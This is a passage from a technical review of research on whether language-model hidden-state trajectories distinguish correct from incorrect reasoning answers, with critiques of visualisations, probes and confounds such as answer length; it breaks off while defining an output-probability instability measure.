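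## Whether correct and incorrect answers separate in a two-dimensional plot

Correct and incorrect answers mostly overlap in two dimensions when researchers choose the axes without using correctness labels. The main exception is *CLUE* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which reports visible clusters in PCA plots of long maths solutions. Few researchers measure the separation in their plots, so much of the evidence is descriptions of how the plots look.

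### Six latent steps per problem

Duraipandian and colleagues plotted correct and incorrect answers from COCONUT and CODI, which both take six latent steps on every problem. Differences in reasoning length therefore cannot explain any pattern in the plots, but the problems answered correctly may still differ in difficulty from those answered incorrectly.

The study ran both models on 8,792 GSM8K problems and projected the 52,752 hidden states with five methods. The paper also mentions a limit of 500 problems per topic, which would give 2,934 problems, but its captions give 8,792. About 85% of the problems belong to GSM8K's training set, and both models had trained on GSM8K, so some correct answers may come from memory.

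| Method | COCONUT | CODI | Right against wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | Two lobes, early steps and late steps | The same, along the other axis | Average paths nearly coincide in COCONUT |
| t-SNE | A disc, with an island of last-step states | A more diffuse disc | Weak signal in both |
| UMAP | One region per step | Two clusters: the middle steps, and the first and last | Not discussed |
| PHATE | One region per step, with first and last close together | Two compact lobes with the steps mixed | Not discussed |
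| DMD | A butterfly that spreads with each step | Two dense lobes | Not discussed |

In COCONUT's PCA plot, the average paths for correct and incorrect answers nearly overlap as they zigzag between the lobes. Duraipandian and colleagues conclude that linear PCA "cannot separate correct from incorrect trajectories on this model". In both models, the main axes encode how far along the six reasoning steps a state is.

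Pooling all six steps makes correct and incorrect answers hard to separate, because differences between steps dominate the projection. Running PCA on one step at a time, or subtracting each step's average first, might reveal a difference. t-SNE doesn't depend on a few directions of high variance, but it separated the answers little better.

PHATE and DMD are less common methods. PHATE links each point to its nearest neighbours, as UMAP does, and places two points close together if random walks starting from them spread over the links in similar ways. DMD (dynamic mode decomposition) fits a linear rule that turns each state into the next and uses the rule's main directions as axes.

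The DMD plots may be misleading. Duraipandian and colleagues report that the fitted rule has rank five, the maximum for a single path of six points, so they seem to have fitted a separate rule to each problem. In that case, dots from different problems don't share axes. The directions also have no fixed sign, so one path could run left and a nearly identical one right, which alone could produce the two wings of a butterfly shape.

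In all of these plots, colour shows the step and only the marker's shape shows whether the answer was right, so a modest difference between right and wrong answers would be hard to see among more than 50,000 markers. Duraipandian and colleagues call COCONUT's dynamics "unstable", by which they mean that its states spread out from step to step. They use the term for the model as a whole, including its right answers. SIM-CoT, a variant that trains each latent step to match a written one, made the plots tighter for both models without changing their basic shapes.

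None of the plots has a separation score, but the researchers measured small differences between right and wrong answers in the full 768 dimensions, both in the length of the path and its sensitivity to noise. The groups can therefore look alike in a plot even though their hidden states differ.

### A strong signal that PCA drops

A two-dimensional plot can miss a large difference between correct and incorrect answers. Suppose hidden states vary in three independent directions, and correct and incorrect answers are equally common. The two groups differ only along the first direction, where their means are 2 apart and each group has a standard deviation of 1. Along the other two directions, both groups have the same mean, with a standard deviation of 10 along the second and 8 along the third.

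A probe that reads the first direction does well. The difference between a random right answer and a random wrong one has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of √2. The right answer therefore scores higher with probability Φ(2/√2) = 0.92, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and this probability is the AUROC. PCA, however, looks only at variance:

| Direction | Variance | Share of variance | AUROC |
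|---|---|---|---|
| First (correctness) | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1.2% | 0.92 |
| Second | 100 | 60.2% | 0.50 |
| Third | 64 | 38.6% | 0.50 |

(In the first row, the second 1 is the variance from the gap between the groups.) A two-dimensional PCA plot keeps 98.8% of the variance but none of the correctness signal. The correctness direction would enter the plot only if the group averages were almost 16 standard deviations apart, and at that distance the groups would not overlap.

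Correct and incorrect answers can look mixed together even when plotted along the direction that best separates them. Two normally distributed groups of equal size whose averages are 2 standard deviations apart merge into a single hump with no gap. Someone looking for two separate clouds could easily miss this signal, even though its AUROC is 0.92.

Real hidden states vary in far more than three directions. Carson and Reisizadeh needed 40 components to capture about half of the variance. Overlap between correct and incorrect answers in a PCA plot is therefore very weak evidence that the hidden states lack information about correctness.

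The useful direction may also change during an answer. *Search for Truth from Reasoning* (2026) reports that the correctness signal is entangled with the kind of reasoning in each sentence, such as planning or recalling a fact, so a single linear probe for all sentences works less well than it could. Its t-SNE plot shows kinds of reasoning rather than correctness, just as Sun and colleagues' plot shows step numbers.

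### Random labels that a supervised axis separates

Supervised axes have the opposite problem: they can show a clear separation when there is no signal. Suppose 200 answers, each with a 4,096-dimensional hidden state, are labeled right or wrong by coin toss. An axis that places every "right" answer at +1 and every "wrong" one at −1 has to satisfy 200 linear equations, one per answer, in 4,096 unknown weights. Unless some hidden state is a linear combination of the others, infinitely many axes will work. The plot will show perfect separation, but the same axis won't separate new answers.

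Collecting more answers only slowly reduces the risk that a supervised axis will separate correct from incorrect answers by chance. If the points have no special alignment, a linear rule with 4,096 weights can reproduce any labelling of 4,096 answers, and half of all possible labellings of 8,192. A supervised plot is therefore evidence of separation only if it shows answers that were not used to choose the axis.

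#### A plot along a probe's direction

Dong, Yan and colleagues (2026) included a plot with this kind of axis in *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons*. They used problems from the AIME, a US mathematics competition, and kept the 15 for which Qwen3-32B produced exactly four right and four wrong solutions. They then ran these 120 solutions through smaller Qwen3 models, recorded the activations inside the MLPs at the last token before the final answer, and trained a probe on 131,072 of these activations. The probe's weights define the axis of the plot. The average curve for successful solutions stays higher on this axis, while the curve for failed solutions fluctuates more and drifts downwards.

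The probe had more than 1,300 weights for each of its 96 training solutions. Training pushes successful solutions towards one end of the probe's axis, and with so many weights, a gap between the two curves would appear for the training solutions even if the labels were random. Dong and colleagues do not say whether they plotted solutions from outside the training set.

The test results are more informative. On AIME, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.76 with the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 0.72 with the 4-billion one. Since every problem has as many right solutions as wrong ones, difficulty cannot explain these results. However, the data were split by solution rather than by problem, so the probe had usually been trained on other solutions to the same problem and may have learned to recognise the correct final number.

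If the plotted solutions come from the same set, the curves show how a small model processes a larger model's mistakes, so they would not be evidence of instability in the larger model.

#### Smooth and jagged paths through the layers

Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026) begin *Truth as a Trajectory* with a similar figure, in which correct answers follow smooth paths through the layers and incorrect ones make sharp turns. They acknowledge in the caption that their supervised projection "amplifies separation".

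Their own measurements don't support the contrast between smooth and jagged paths. They computed the length, speed, acceleration, change in acceleration and curvature of the paths in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-14B. They used the correct answers to derive rules from these measures, which should make the results look better than they are. Speed was the best predictor, but no measure consistently matched the language model's own accuracy, and the results for Qwen were even less consistent. If the paths of incorrect answers generally turned sharply, curvature should have been a better predictor.

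### Held-out results for learned trajectories

Damirchi and colleagues therefore trained a classifier, which they call TaT, to find the relevant pattern:

1. Give the language model a question followed by one of the dataset's candidate answers.
2. For each token, subtract the hidden state before each layer from the one after it.
3. Arrange these changes in one long sequence, with all layers of the first token first, then all layers of the second, and so on.
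4. Feed the sequence to an LSTM, a small neural network that reads one item at a time and keeps a running summary.
5. Convert the final summary into a probability that the candidate is correct.

TaT was trained on one dataset and tested on others, which avoids the problem with supervised plots. With Llama, TaT's accuracy on the other datasets averaged 70.4% across eight training sets, compared with 64.6% for a linear probe on a single middle-layer hidden state. TaT's advantage was larger with Qwen2.5-14B, at 9 to 17 points.

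But the LSTM has millions of weights and takes every token and layer as input, so it could beat a linear probe for reasons unrelated to the shape of the path. Damirchi and colleagues ran two further comparisons that help separate these explanations. The table shows Llama's average accuracy on datasets other than the training set. ARC has easy and hard versions, both made up of school science questions, and OpenBookQA has science questions that come with a relevant fact.

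| Input to the classifier | Trained on ARC-Challenge | Trained on ARC-Easy | Trained on OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden state (linear probe) | 70.5 | 71.0 | 65.1 |
| Changes between layers, order ignored | 73.2 | 72.8 | 72.7 |
| Changes between layers, in order (TaT) | 79.3 | 76.3 | 76.8 |
| Hidden states themselves, in order | 83.6 | 76.6 | 69.9 |

TaT outperforms the version that ignores order by 4 to 6 points, so the order of the changes seems to matter, though the two versions also use different kinds of network. The case for using changes instead of the hidden states themselves is weaker, because the hidden states do better with one training set, equally well with another and worse with the third. In their abstract for the July 2026 ACL conference, Damirchi and colleagues replaced "geometric invariants" with "structural patterns", which fits these mixed results better.

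TaT's score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, looks too good in one case. It reached 96.9% after training on ARC-Challenge but only 85.1% after training on BoolQ itself. A classifier would normally do best on the kind of question it trained on, so something about the way the test presents BoolQ's candidates may reveal which one is correct. A candidate's length could also be a clue, since each token makes the LSTM's input longer, and Damirchi and colleagues report no baseline that uses length alone.

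TaT also evaluates answers from the dataset rather than the model's own chains of thought, which Damirchi and colleagues leave to future work. Their results are good evidence that layer-to-layer changes carry information about whether an answer is correct, but they don't show that this information is visible in two dimensions or that it comes from unstable reasoning.

### Distance to the average right and wrong solution

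CLUE provides the strongest evidence that right and wrong solutions separate in a geometrically simple way. Liang and colleagues designed it to have nothing to train beyond two averages:

1. Record the hidden states in all layers at the marker that opens the model's thinking and at the marker that closes it.
2. Subtract the first set from the second. The result, Δh, has one vector per layer.
3. Average Δh over 10,000 correct solutions, and separately over 10,000 incorrect ones. These averages are the success and failure centroids.
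4. For a new solution, measure the Euclidean distance to each centroid in every layer and average the distances over the layers.
5. Call the solution correct if the success centroid is closer.

The subtraction should remove some of what the prompt contributes. The two markers are also the same for every solution, so differences in the latest token cannot affect the result.

The reference solutions are for AIME problems from 1983 to 2023 and problems from the harder levels of the MATH collection. Liang and colleagues tested CLUE on AIME 2024 and 2025, with 64 solutions per problem. The table gives percentages for two models, Nemotron with 1.5 billion parameters and Polaris with 4 billion. The "simple guess" column shows the score from always guessing the more common outcome, calculated from the models' success rates.

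| Test | Simple guess | CLUE | Right solutions identified | Wrong solutions identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron, AIME 2024 | 55.0 | 80.9 | 72.9 | 87.4 |
| Nemotron, AIME 2025 | 65.0 | 85.2 | 82.9 | 86.4 |
| Polaris, AIME 2024 | 79.2 | 81.1 | 89.5 | 51.3 |
| Polaris, AIME 2025 | 75.4 | 77.7 | 80.7 | 70.1 |

The Nemotron results are impressive for such a simple rule. For Polaris, CLUE beats the simple guess by only about 2 points, although it identifies more of both groups than chance would.

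Because the test problems are new, memorised labels can't explain CLUE's results. But Liang and colleagues describe no control for length or difficulty, and both could strongly affect the results. The correct reference solutions probably come more often from easier problems, so the centroids may partly represent easy and hard problems. Some wrong solutions presumably hit the token limit before the model finished thinking, and Liang and colleagues don't explain how they handled solutions without a closing marker.

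On general questions about subjects such as law and physics, CLUE was right 60.4% of the time with Nemotron and 59.2% with Polaris. The table for this test lists two counts per model, apparently of correct and incorrect solutions. If so, always guessing the more common outcome would have scored 68.4% with Nemotron and 56.1% with Polaris.

#### Choosing among solutions to one problem

Liang and colleagues also used CLUE to rank the 64 solutions to each problem, so differences in difficulty between problems don't affect the ranking. For Nemotron on AIME 2024, the solution closest to the success centroid was correct for 66.7% of the problems, while a randomly chosen one was correct 45.0% of the time. At least one of the 64 solutions was correct for 76.7% of the problems, so CLUE ranked a correct solution first for most of the problems that had one.

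Across three models and three tests, the other eight comparisons are much weaker, ranging from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.5. The AIME has 30 problems a year, so one problem is worth 3.3 points.

On AIME 2025, CLUE reached its highest classification accuracy, 85.2%, on Nemotron's solutions, but choosing the top-ranked solution raised the success rate only from 35.0% to 40.0%, when the maximum possible was 63.3%. Much of the classification accuracy may therefore come from recognising which problems the model can solve, rather than which attempts went wrong. The differences between attempts could also partly reflect their length.

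Liang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, which gives a model feedback on its wrong answers, separates correct from incorrect answers more cleanly than training on examples of correct reasoning. Their evidence includes a test in which Nemotron's hidden states helped to choose among solutions by a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Accuracy rose from 76.7% to 80.0%, a gain of one problem out of 30.

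#### The clusters in CLUE's plots

Liang and colleagues also ran ordinary PCA on Δh, one layer at a time. In their plots, correct and incorrect solutions overlap in the early layers, begin to separate in the middle ones and form "compact, well-defined clusters" in the last. This is the clearest claim that the groups separate without a supervised projection.

The clusters look more separate than expected from the test results. CLUE's best result is close to 84%, the highest accuracy any rule can achieve on two normal groups 2 standard deviations apart. As the earlier example showed, groups at that distance merge into one hump. Clearly separate clusters would normally allow higher accuracy, unless the plotted solutions are easier to tell apart than those in the test.

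Liang and colleagues appear to have plotted the reference solutions, which come from two collections of different difficulty, MATH and AIME. If most of the correct solutions come from MATH and most of the incorrect ones from AIME, the clusters could partly reflect the difference between the collections. Colouring the same plot by collection would test this.

The only number reported with the plots is the distance between the centroids of correct and incorrect answers, which grows from layer to layer. But hidden states tend to get larger in later layers, which can increase the distance between any two groups. To show better separation, the distance would have to be divided by the spread within the groups. A more direct test would be to apply the nearest-centroid rule to the two plotted coordinates and measure its accuracy on new problems, with the PCA axes fixed in advance.

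### Separation scores and plots of false statements

A separation score is useful only if it measures separation in the hidden states and not just in the plot. The silhouette score, a common choice, compares each point's average distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) gives an example where UMAP split one class in two in one run and kept it together in another, with the same settings. The plot that kept the class together had the higher silhouette score, but the score used only the plotted positions, so it could not show whether the split existed in the data.

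Separation scores computed in the full space can also mislead. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) compares hidden states for truthful and hallucinated (false) answers, using a separation ratio that requires no trained classifier. For Llama 3.1 8B on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, the ratio was highest at the first block, yet the two groups overlap heavily in that block's PCA and t-SNE plots. The paper attributes the high ratio to differences in wording. On synthetic data, the ratio peaked in later blocks, where the plots of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B show clearer clusters.

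The way researchers assemble the data can also create a difference between clusters. *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis* (2026) reduces hidden states to 100 principal components and groups them with k-means. The plot forms a horn that follows the layers, and two of the clusters have a slightly higher hallucination rate than the others. However, each hallucinated response contributed vectors from five layers and each correct one from 32. Clusters that follow the layers would therefore differ in hallucination rate because the two kinds of response cover different layers. The number of clusters used was also the one that produced the most extreme rates.

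Some kinds of error separate moderately well from correct answers. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes hallucinations that draw on knowledge the model associates with the subject from those that don't. In t-SNE plots, the unassociated hallucinations lie somewhat apart, while the associated ones mix with true answers. Detectors that use hidden states also do significantly better on unassociated hallucinations. The plots therefore seem to show whether the model is recalling something about the subject, which is only loosely related to whether its answer is true.

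## Whether errors show as more movement or less

Studies disagree about how failing reasoning changes the path of hidden states, which suggests that instability is not a single property. Some find that hidden states move erratically in wrong answers, which Damirchi and colleagues, for example, drew as jagged paths. Others find too little movement, such as the shorter last step that Sun and colleagues measured. Much of the disagreement comes from what each group counts as movement, and some from the length of the answers.

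### Total, average and net movement

In *Tracing the Traces* (2025), Vilas, Yousefi and colleagues separate three kinds of change: the net change from the start of the reasoning to its end, the change accumulated along the way, and how much the intermediate moves advance towards the end state. These measures can rank even a single pair of answers differently. The table uses invented numbers for a right answer of 2,000 tokens and a wrong one of 5,000.

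| Measure | Right answer | Wrong answer | The wrong answer seems to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step | 42 | 40 | Move less |
| Accumulated change | 84,000 | 200,000 | Move more |
| Net change | 60 | 60 | Move equally far |
| Directness | 0.0007 | 0.0003 | Wander more |
| Net change per token | 0.030 | 0.012 | Make less progress |

The only difference here that doesn't come from length is the 5% gap in average step. The third signal of Vilas and colleagues has a similar problem. A natural measure of it is the average cosine between each move and the straight line from start to end. The parts of the moves that lie along this line add up to the net change, so if all moves are the same size, the average cosine equals directness. When Gjølbye and colleagues corrected for length, the apparent wandering on hard programming problems reversed, which shows how much length can matter.

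Separating the three signals can therefore explain why one group finds more movement in wrong answers and another finds less when they use different measures. But groups also disagree when they all measure the average step between tokens, and separating the signals can't explain that.

### First errors as departures from correct steps

Alvarez and Baheri make the clearest claim that errors are excursions. They tested GeoReason on two collections of maths solutions with labelled steps (ProcessBench and PRM800K) and on two sets about false statements (HaluEval and TruthfulQA). They used one Qwen, one Llama and one Mistral model, and represented each step as the average of its tokens' last-layer hidden states. The models appear to have read existing solutions. If so, the hidden states show how a model processes someone else's error.

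The teacher, which uses correctness labels, projects each step onto 16 dimensions, then combines the step's position, its distance from the correct steps, the length and direction of the latest move, and how much that move differs from the one before. The student processes the raw hidden states of the whole solution in both directions, so it can't detect an error while the model is still writing.

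The table gives the AUROC for telling wrong steps from correct ones, followed by the accuracy in finding the first error.

| Method | ProcessBench | PRM800K | HaluEval | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.910 (68.7%) | 0.985 (88.4%) | 0.940 (68.7%) | 0.960 (93.2%) |
| Student | 0.750 (34.4%) | 0.998 (92.9%) | 0.884 (78.6%) | 0.965 (96.8%) |
| Linear probe | 0.678 (24.4%) | 0.913 (68.8%) | 0.786 (68.7%) | 0.900 (89.3%) |
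| Token entropy | 0.571 (46.3%) | 0.545 (43.8%) | 0.508 (42.3%) | 0.644 (68.5%) |

The student beats the linear probe everywhere, but on ProcessBench it finds the first error less often than token entropy does. A step's position could also help both versions, since every step after the first error counts as wrong. Alvarez and Baheri report no baseline that uses position alone.

#### How the labels help the teacher

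The teacher's scores are hard to interpret because they are based on distances from the average of the solution's own correct steps. Each correct step pulls this average towards itself, so correct steps would tend to be closer to it than wrong ones even if both were random draws from the same distribution, with equal spread in all 16 dimensions. In that case, the average squared distance in a solution with five correct steps would be 1.5 times as large for a wrong step as for a correct one, and distance alone would give an AUROC of about 0.79. The AUROC would be 0.91 with three correct steps and 0.65 with ten.

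The same effect could explain why the teacher transfers so well between language models. When Alvarez and Baheri trained it on one model and tested it on another, its AUROC stayed between 0.90 and 0.92, while the student's fell to between 0.33 and 0.59. They conclude that the teacher captures an instability signal intrinsic to the geometry, but the teacher also receives the labels of every new solution, an advantage it would have with any model.

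On datasets left out of training, the teacher reached 0.91 for TruthfulQA and 0.87 for HaluEval, but only 0.69 for PRM800K and 0.59 for ProcessBench. Step-by-step maths solutions probably have more correct steps, which would weaken the effect. A simple check would leave each correct step out of the average when measuring that step's distance from it.

Even if the excursions are real, they may be differences in position more than in movement. In a plot of the projected states, 83.9% of first errors fall more than one standard deviation from the correct steps. This is less extreme than it sounds, because about 61% of normally distributed points in two dimensions lie outside a one-standard-deviation circle around their own centre. Alvarez and Baheri don't report how well position and movement work separately.

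### Stalled paths that also count as winding

Jiang and colleagues describe wrong answers as both stalled and unstable. They tested TRACED on two reasoning models and two ordinary ones, using six question sets that range from grade-school maths to the morals of fables. Each model answered every question ten times, and they put all answers to a question in the same data split.

TRACED weights the last-layer states by their effect on the next-token scores and projects them onto its eight supervised directions. For each answer, it then computes progress (net change per token) and average curvature. It fits one normal distribution to the right answers and another to the wrong ones, and labels a new answer right or wrong according to which distribution makes it more probable.

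TRACED's AUROC ranges from 0.62 to 0.87. It beats a linear probe on the last token in 22 of 24 comparisons, and its average lead over all 24 is about 0.03. For the reasoning model based on Llama, removing the supervised directions only modestly lowered the area under the precision-recall curve, a related score, from 0.661 to 0.624 on graduate-level science questions and from 0.828 to 0.813 on GSM8K.

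Progress alone did better than curvature alone for every model and question set. But this measure of progress depends directly on answer length. When Jiang and colleagues split the answers into three groups by number of reasoning steps, the AUROC stayed between 0.75 and 0.78 in each. This is evidence that length alone doesn't explain the result, although the groups are broad and answers with the same number of steps can differ greatly in token count.

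#### Growth with length

As a second argument about progress, Jiang and colleagues plot net change against answer length on logarithmic scales, where a straight path has a slope of 1 and a random walk a slope of 0.5. The slope was 0.82 for right answers and 0.53 for wrong ones, so they conclude that right answers move in a consistent direction while wrong ones drift.

The averaging makes these slopes hard to trust. For every multiple of 200 tokens, the paper describes averaging all answers within 10,000 tokens of that length. The average for 2,000 tokens would then include answers of up to 12,000 tokens, and the average for 8,000 would include all of those answers and more. The 10,000 may be a misprint. But if the slope of 0.82 is right, a 16,000-token answer ends about 36 times as far from its start as a 200-token answer does, which would be surprising because last-layer states mainly have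 to predict the next token.

#### What high curvature may mean

Jiang and colleagues state that steps in wrong answers have "vastly larger covariances" than those in right answers, which means the steps are larger. In their formula, larger steps lower the curvature if the turns stay the same, yet they find higher curvature in wrong answers.

Both statements could be true because the covariances cover all dimensions, while the curvature covers only eight, which favour the movements of right answers.

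The high curvature could also come from the averaging. Suppose a path has 100 right-angled turns and every step has length 1. Its average curvature is 1. If one step shrinks to 0.05, the curvature at that point becomes 400 and the average rises to about 5. A few tokens at which the state hardly moves can therefore dominate the average, so high curvature may indicate brief stalls instead of sharp turns. In that case, the two TRACED measures would be consistent with the studies that find too little movement.

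### Larger steps in right answers, but only in reasoning models

In *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, Furuya and Tanimura reach the opposite conclusion about step size. In Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model, hidden states changed more from token to token for right answers than for wrong ones, mostly near the end and across many of the upper layers. Changes between layers were also larger for right answers, but only at a few depths. The gap was widest in maths and the natural sciences and small in history and law. They found little difference in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which isn't a reasoning model.

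The StALT score is based on this pattern. For each token, it averages the size of the change since the previous token across all layers, giving more weight to layers that alter the state most, and then averages the result over all tokens. The weights are exponential, so a layer whose change is 5 units larger than another's gets about 150 times the weight. For Qwen3-1.7B on MATH-500, StALT has the same AUROC, 0.777, as a version that uses only the layer with the largest change. In practice, StALT is close to the average change between tokens at a single layer.

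The plain average step, which weights all layers equally, shows more directly whether errors come with more movement or less. In the table, an AUROC above 0.5 for the average step means that right answers have larger steps, and for the token count it means that right answers are shorter.

| Model | Step, MATH-500 | Step, GSM8K | Token count, MATH-500 | Token count, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
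| Qwen3-4B | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (not a reasoning model) | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (not a reasoning model) | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.79 | 0.67 |

In the last two models the direction reverses, and steps are larger in wrong answers. A difference in definition can't explain the reversal, because the measure and the questions are the same. The unit of movement affects the result too. Sun and colleagues also ran Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on GSM8K and found that the final move between marked steps was shorter in wrong answers, whereas the average step between tokens is larger in wrong answers here.

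Answer length is a serious alternative explanation. Token count predicts correctness better than the average step does in every reasoning model in the table. Across seven models and five question sets, token count does at least as well as StALT in 25 of 35 cases. StALT still predicted correctness when Furuya and Tanimura compared answers of similar length, but they report this check for only one model and one question set.

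The paper also reports AUROCs of 0.16 to 0.19 for cosine similarity between successive states, using the Qwen3 models on GSM8K. It concludes that the signal lies mainly in the size of the movement, not its direction. But high similarity means little change, so these AUROCs should be subtracted from 1 before they are compared with those for step size. That gives 0.81 to 0.84, slightly better than the AUROCs for average step size. So these models' correct answers tend to have larger angles between successive states as well as larger steps.

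#### What a common length does to the comparison

Furuya and Tanimura rescale every answer to a common length to show where the difference occurs. This shouldn't change the step sizes if they measure the steps before rescaling, but it changes which parts of the answers they compare.

A reasoning model first thinks and then writes up its answer. Suppose the write-up always takes 400 tokens. It then begins at 80% of a right answer of 2,000 tokens and at 96% of a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens. Between those points, a comparison by percentage of length matches the right answer's write-up with the wrong answer's thinking. If steps tend to be larger in write-ups, right answers will seem to move more near the end, even if both answers have equally large steps within each phase. An answer that runs out of tokens has no write-up, which would add to the effect.

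The rescaling can't account for the whole result, because StALT doesn't use it. When Furuya and Tanimura removed the write-up, StALT's AUROC for the Qwen3 models on MATH-500 stayed between 0.70 and 0.78. With only the first quarter of the tokens, it was 0.63 to 0.69. Right answers therefore differ from wrong ones well before the end, perhaps partly because the right answers come from easier questions.

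On GSM8K, the write-up alone predicts correctness about as well as the thinking does, with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.83, which is odd if StALT measures deliberation. Aligning the answers where the thinking ends and comparing them token by token in both directions would test the late difference more fairly.

### Loops in the text

A model can also stall by repeatedly checking its work. Chang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *PRISM*, looked for such loops in four reasoning models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. They split each answer into steps at blank lines and had another language model label each step as setup, computation, verification or final answer. They then counted how often each kind of step followed each other kind.

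| Transition | Wrong answers compared with right ones |
|---|---|
| Computation to verification | 4.1 points more often |
| Verification to more verification | 4.5 points more often |
| Verification back to computation | 5.9 points less often |

Chang and colleagues say that failing answers get trapped in unproductive verification. The differences are consistent with this, but "trapped" is a strong word. Across all answers, a verification step leads to another 44% of the time. A difference of 4.5 percentage points around that value lengthens the average run from about 1.7 verification steps to 1.9.

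They also divided the failures into long and short at 100 steps. In long failures, the model first stated a final answer 28% of the way through and returned to one about eight times, but 90% of the steps after the first statement did not state a final answer. In short failures, it first stated one 58% of the way through and was more likely than in right answers to go straight from computation to a final answer. The number of returns partly reflects length, since a longer answer has more chances to return. Still, the contrast suggests that the model sometimes fails because it can't settle on an answer and sometimes because it settles too soon.

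The loops come from labels on the text, so none of this measures movement in the hidden states. Chang and colleagues examine hidden states separately. For one model on graduate-level science questions, verification steps lie apart from the other kinds of steps in a two-dimensional PCA plot. If this is typical, a model that keeps verifying would make small moves between steps, while one that alternates between computing and verifying would make large ones. The first would look steadier despite making less progress.

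### The directions side by side

The table also includes Wang and colleagues' measurements across layers. "Step" means a reasoning step, except in "average step", where it means the change between tokens.

| Study | Axis | Unit | Layer | Measure | Direction for errors | Length control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alvarez and Baheri | Token | Average over a step | Last | Distance from correct steps | Larger at the first error | None reported |
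| Jiang and colleagues | Token | Token | Last | Net change per token | Smaller | Groups by number of steps |
| Jiang and colleagues | Token | Token | Last | Curvature | Larger | Groups by number of steps |
| Furuya and Tanimura, reasoning models | Token | Token | Average of all | Average step | Smaller | For StALT only, in one model and question set |
| Furuya and Tanimura, other models on maths | Token | Token | Average of all | Average step | Larger | None reported |
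| Chang and colleagues | Token | Paragraph | None (text labels) | Return from verification to computation | Less frequent | Failures split at 100 steps |
| Sun and colleagues | Token | Marked step | Last | Last move between steps | Shorter | Answers with the same number of steps |
| Wang and colleagues | Layer | Average over the answer | All | Path length relative to net change | Smaller | Same number of layers |
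| Wang and colleagues | Layer | Average over the answer | All | Angle between adjacent layers | Larger | Same number of layers |

Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of movement. An answer's hidden states can be far from those of correct steps without moving fast, and their path can have high curvature because they hardly move. Change between layers is also a poor guide to change between tokens. Reasoning models and other models still give conflicting results under the same measure, perhaps because they fail in different ways. When a model repeats the same reasoning, its hidden states could move less than usual, but there is no reason to expect this when it makes one mistake in an otherwise ordinary solution. If so, whether errors show as more or less movement depends on the mix of failures in each dataset, and a monitor tuned to one model could rank another model's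 answers in the wrong order.

### Stability and correctness

A steady path can lead to a wrong answer. Suppose a shop takes 25% off an £80 jacket and then adds 20% tax. The discount brings the price to £60, and the tax raises it to £72. A model might instead combine the two percentages into a 5% discount, multiply 80 by 0.95 and answer £76. Its reasoning is short, direct and free of doubt, and the only mistake is in how it set up the problem.

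The steps after a mistake can also look normal. In GeoReason's plot, only 41.1% of the steps after a first error lie outside the region of correct steps, compared with 83.9% of first errors. A model that has accepted a false premise may then do ordinary algebra with it. Alvarez and Baheri prove that their method can find the first error if it stands out clearly from the correct steps before it, but they acknowledge that no purely geometric method can guarantee finding an error whose hidden states look like those of correct reasoning. Jiang and colleagues note that measuring progress alone might miss a model that moves confidently in the wrong direction.

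A turbulent path can lead to the right answer. If the model writes £76, then starts again and applies the tax to the reduced price, it will reach £72. The correction probably adds a large step and a sharp turn, and it makes the path longer and less direct. Most measures of instability would score this answer as worse than the confident wrong one.

Extra switching also did no visible harm when Chang and colleagues prompted one model to explore several approaches before deciding. The model switched from computation to verification 33% of the time instead of 21%, and returned to computation 37% of the time instead of 27%. Its accuracy on 198 science questions went from 35.9% to 37.9%, but that is only four more right answers in a single run, so it isn't evidence of an improvement.

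Movement and accuracy can also change in opposite directions within one model. When Furuya and Tanimura trained Qwen3-4B on worked solutions and tested it on the same problems, accuracy rose slightly while StALT fell steadily. When they instead put part or all of a solution in the prompt, accuracy rose and StALT fell for both right and wrong answers. On graduate-level science questions, turning on the model's thinking mode raised accuracy but lowered StALT. Furuya and Tanimura suggest that StALT reflects how much reasoning the model does internally, which would explain why it can fall when a problem becomes easier to solve.

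A sharp turn could therefore be an error or the correction of one, and we can't tell which from its size. It would help to restart the model many times from just before and just after the turn, as Subhnil and colleagues did at points along wrong answers. If the restarts from after the turn succeed more often than those from before it, the turn was probably a useful change of plan, and if they succeed less often, the reasoning probably went wrong there.

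## What hidden states add to output probabilities, and whether acting on them helps

Hidden states take a lot of resources to collect, and users of a commercial model usually can't see them. Many services return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, so a hidden-state signal is only worth collecting if it predicts failure better than those probabilities do. The evidence so far is mixed. Sun and colleagues' hidden-state classifier clearly beat one based on next-token probabilities, but Kirin's hidden states only matched a baseline that combined those probabilities with facts about the question.

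A hidden-state method can beat an output baseline even when the full output contains the same information. Llama 3 8B computes its 128,000 next-token scores from the 4,096 numbers of its normalised last-layer state, so anyone with all the scores could normally recover those numbers. But services return scores for only a short list of tokens, and most baselines reduce that list to a single number, such as entropy. A hidden-state method may therefore beat entropy only because entropy discards information that the scores contain.

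### Instability without hidden states

Chen and colleagues measure instability from the 50 likeliest next tokens alone. They rescale those probabilities to add up to 1, which gives a distribution p_t at each token t, and compute:

I_t = D_t + λH_t

H_t is the entropy, −Σ p_t(x) log p_t(x), which is high when many tokens are about equally likely. D_t is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between p_t and the previous distribution. With m as the average of the two distributions, it is

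D_t = ½ KL(p_t ‖ m) + ½ KL(p_{t−1} ‖ m)

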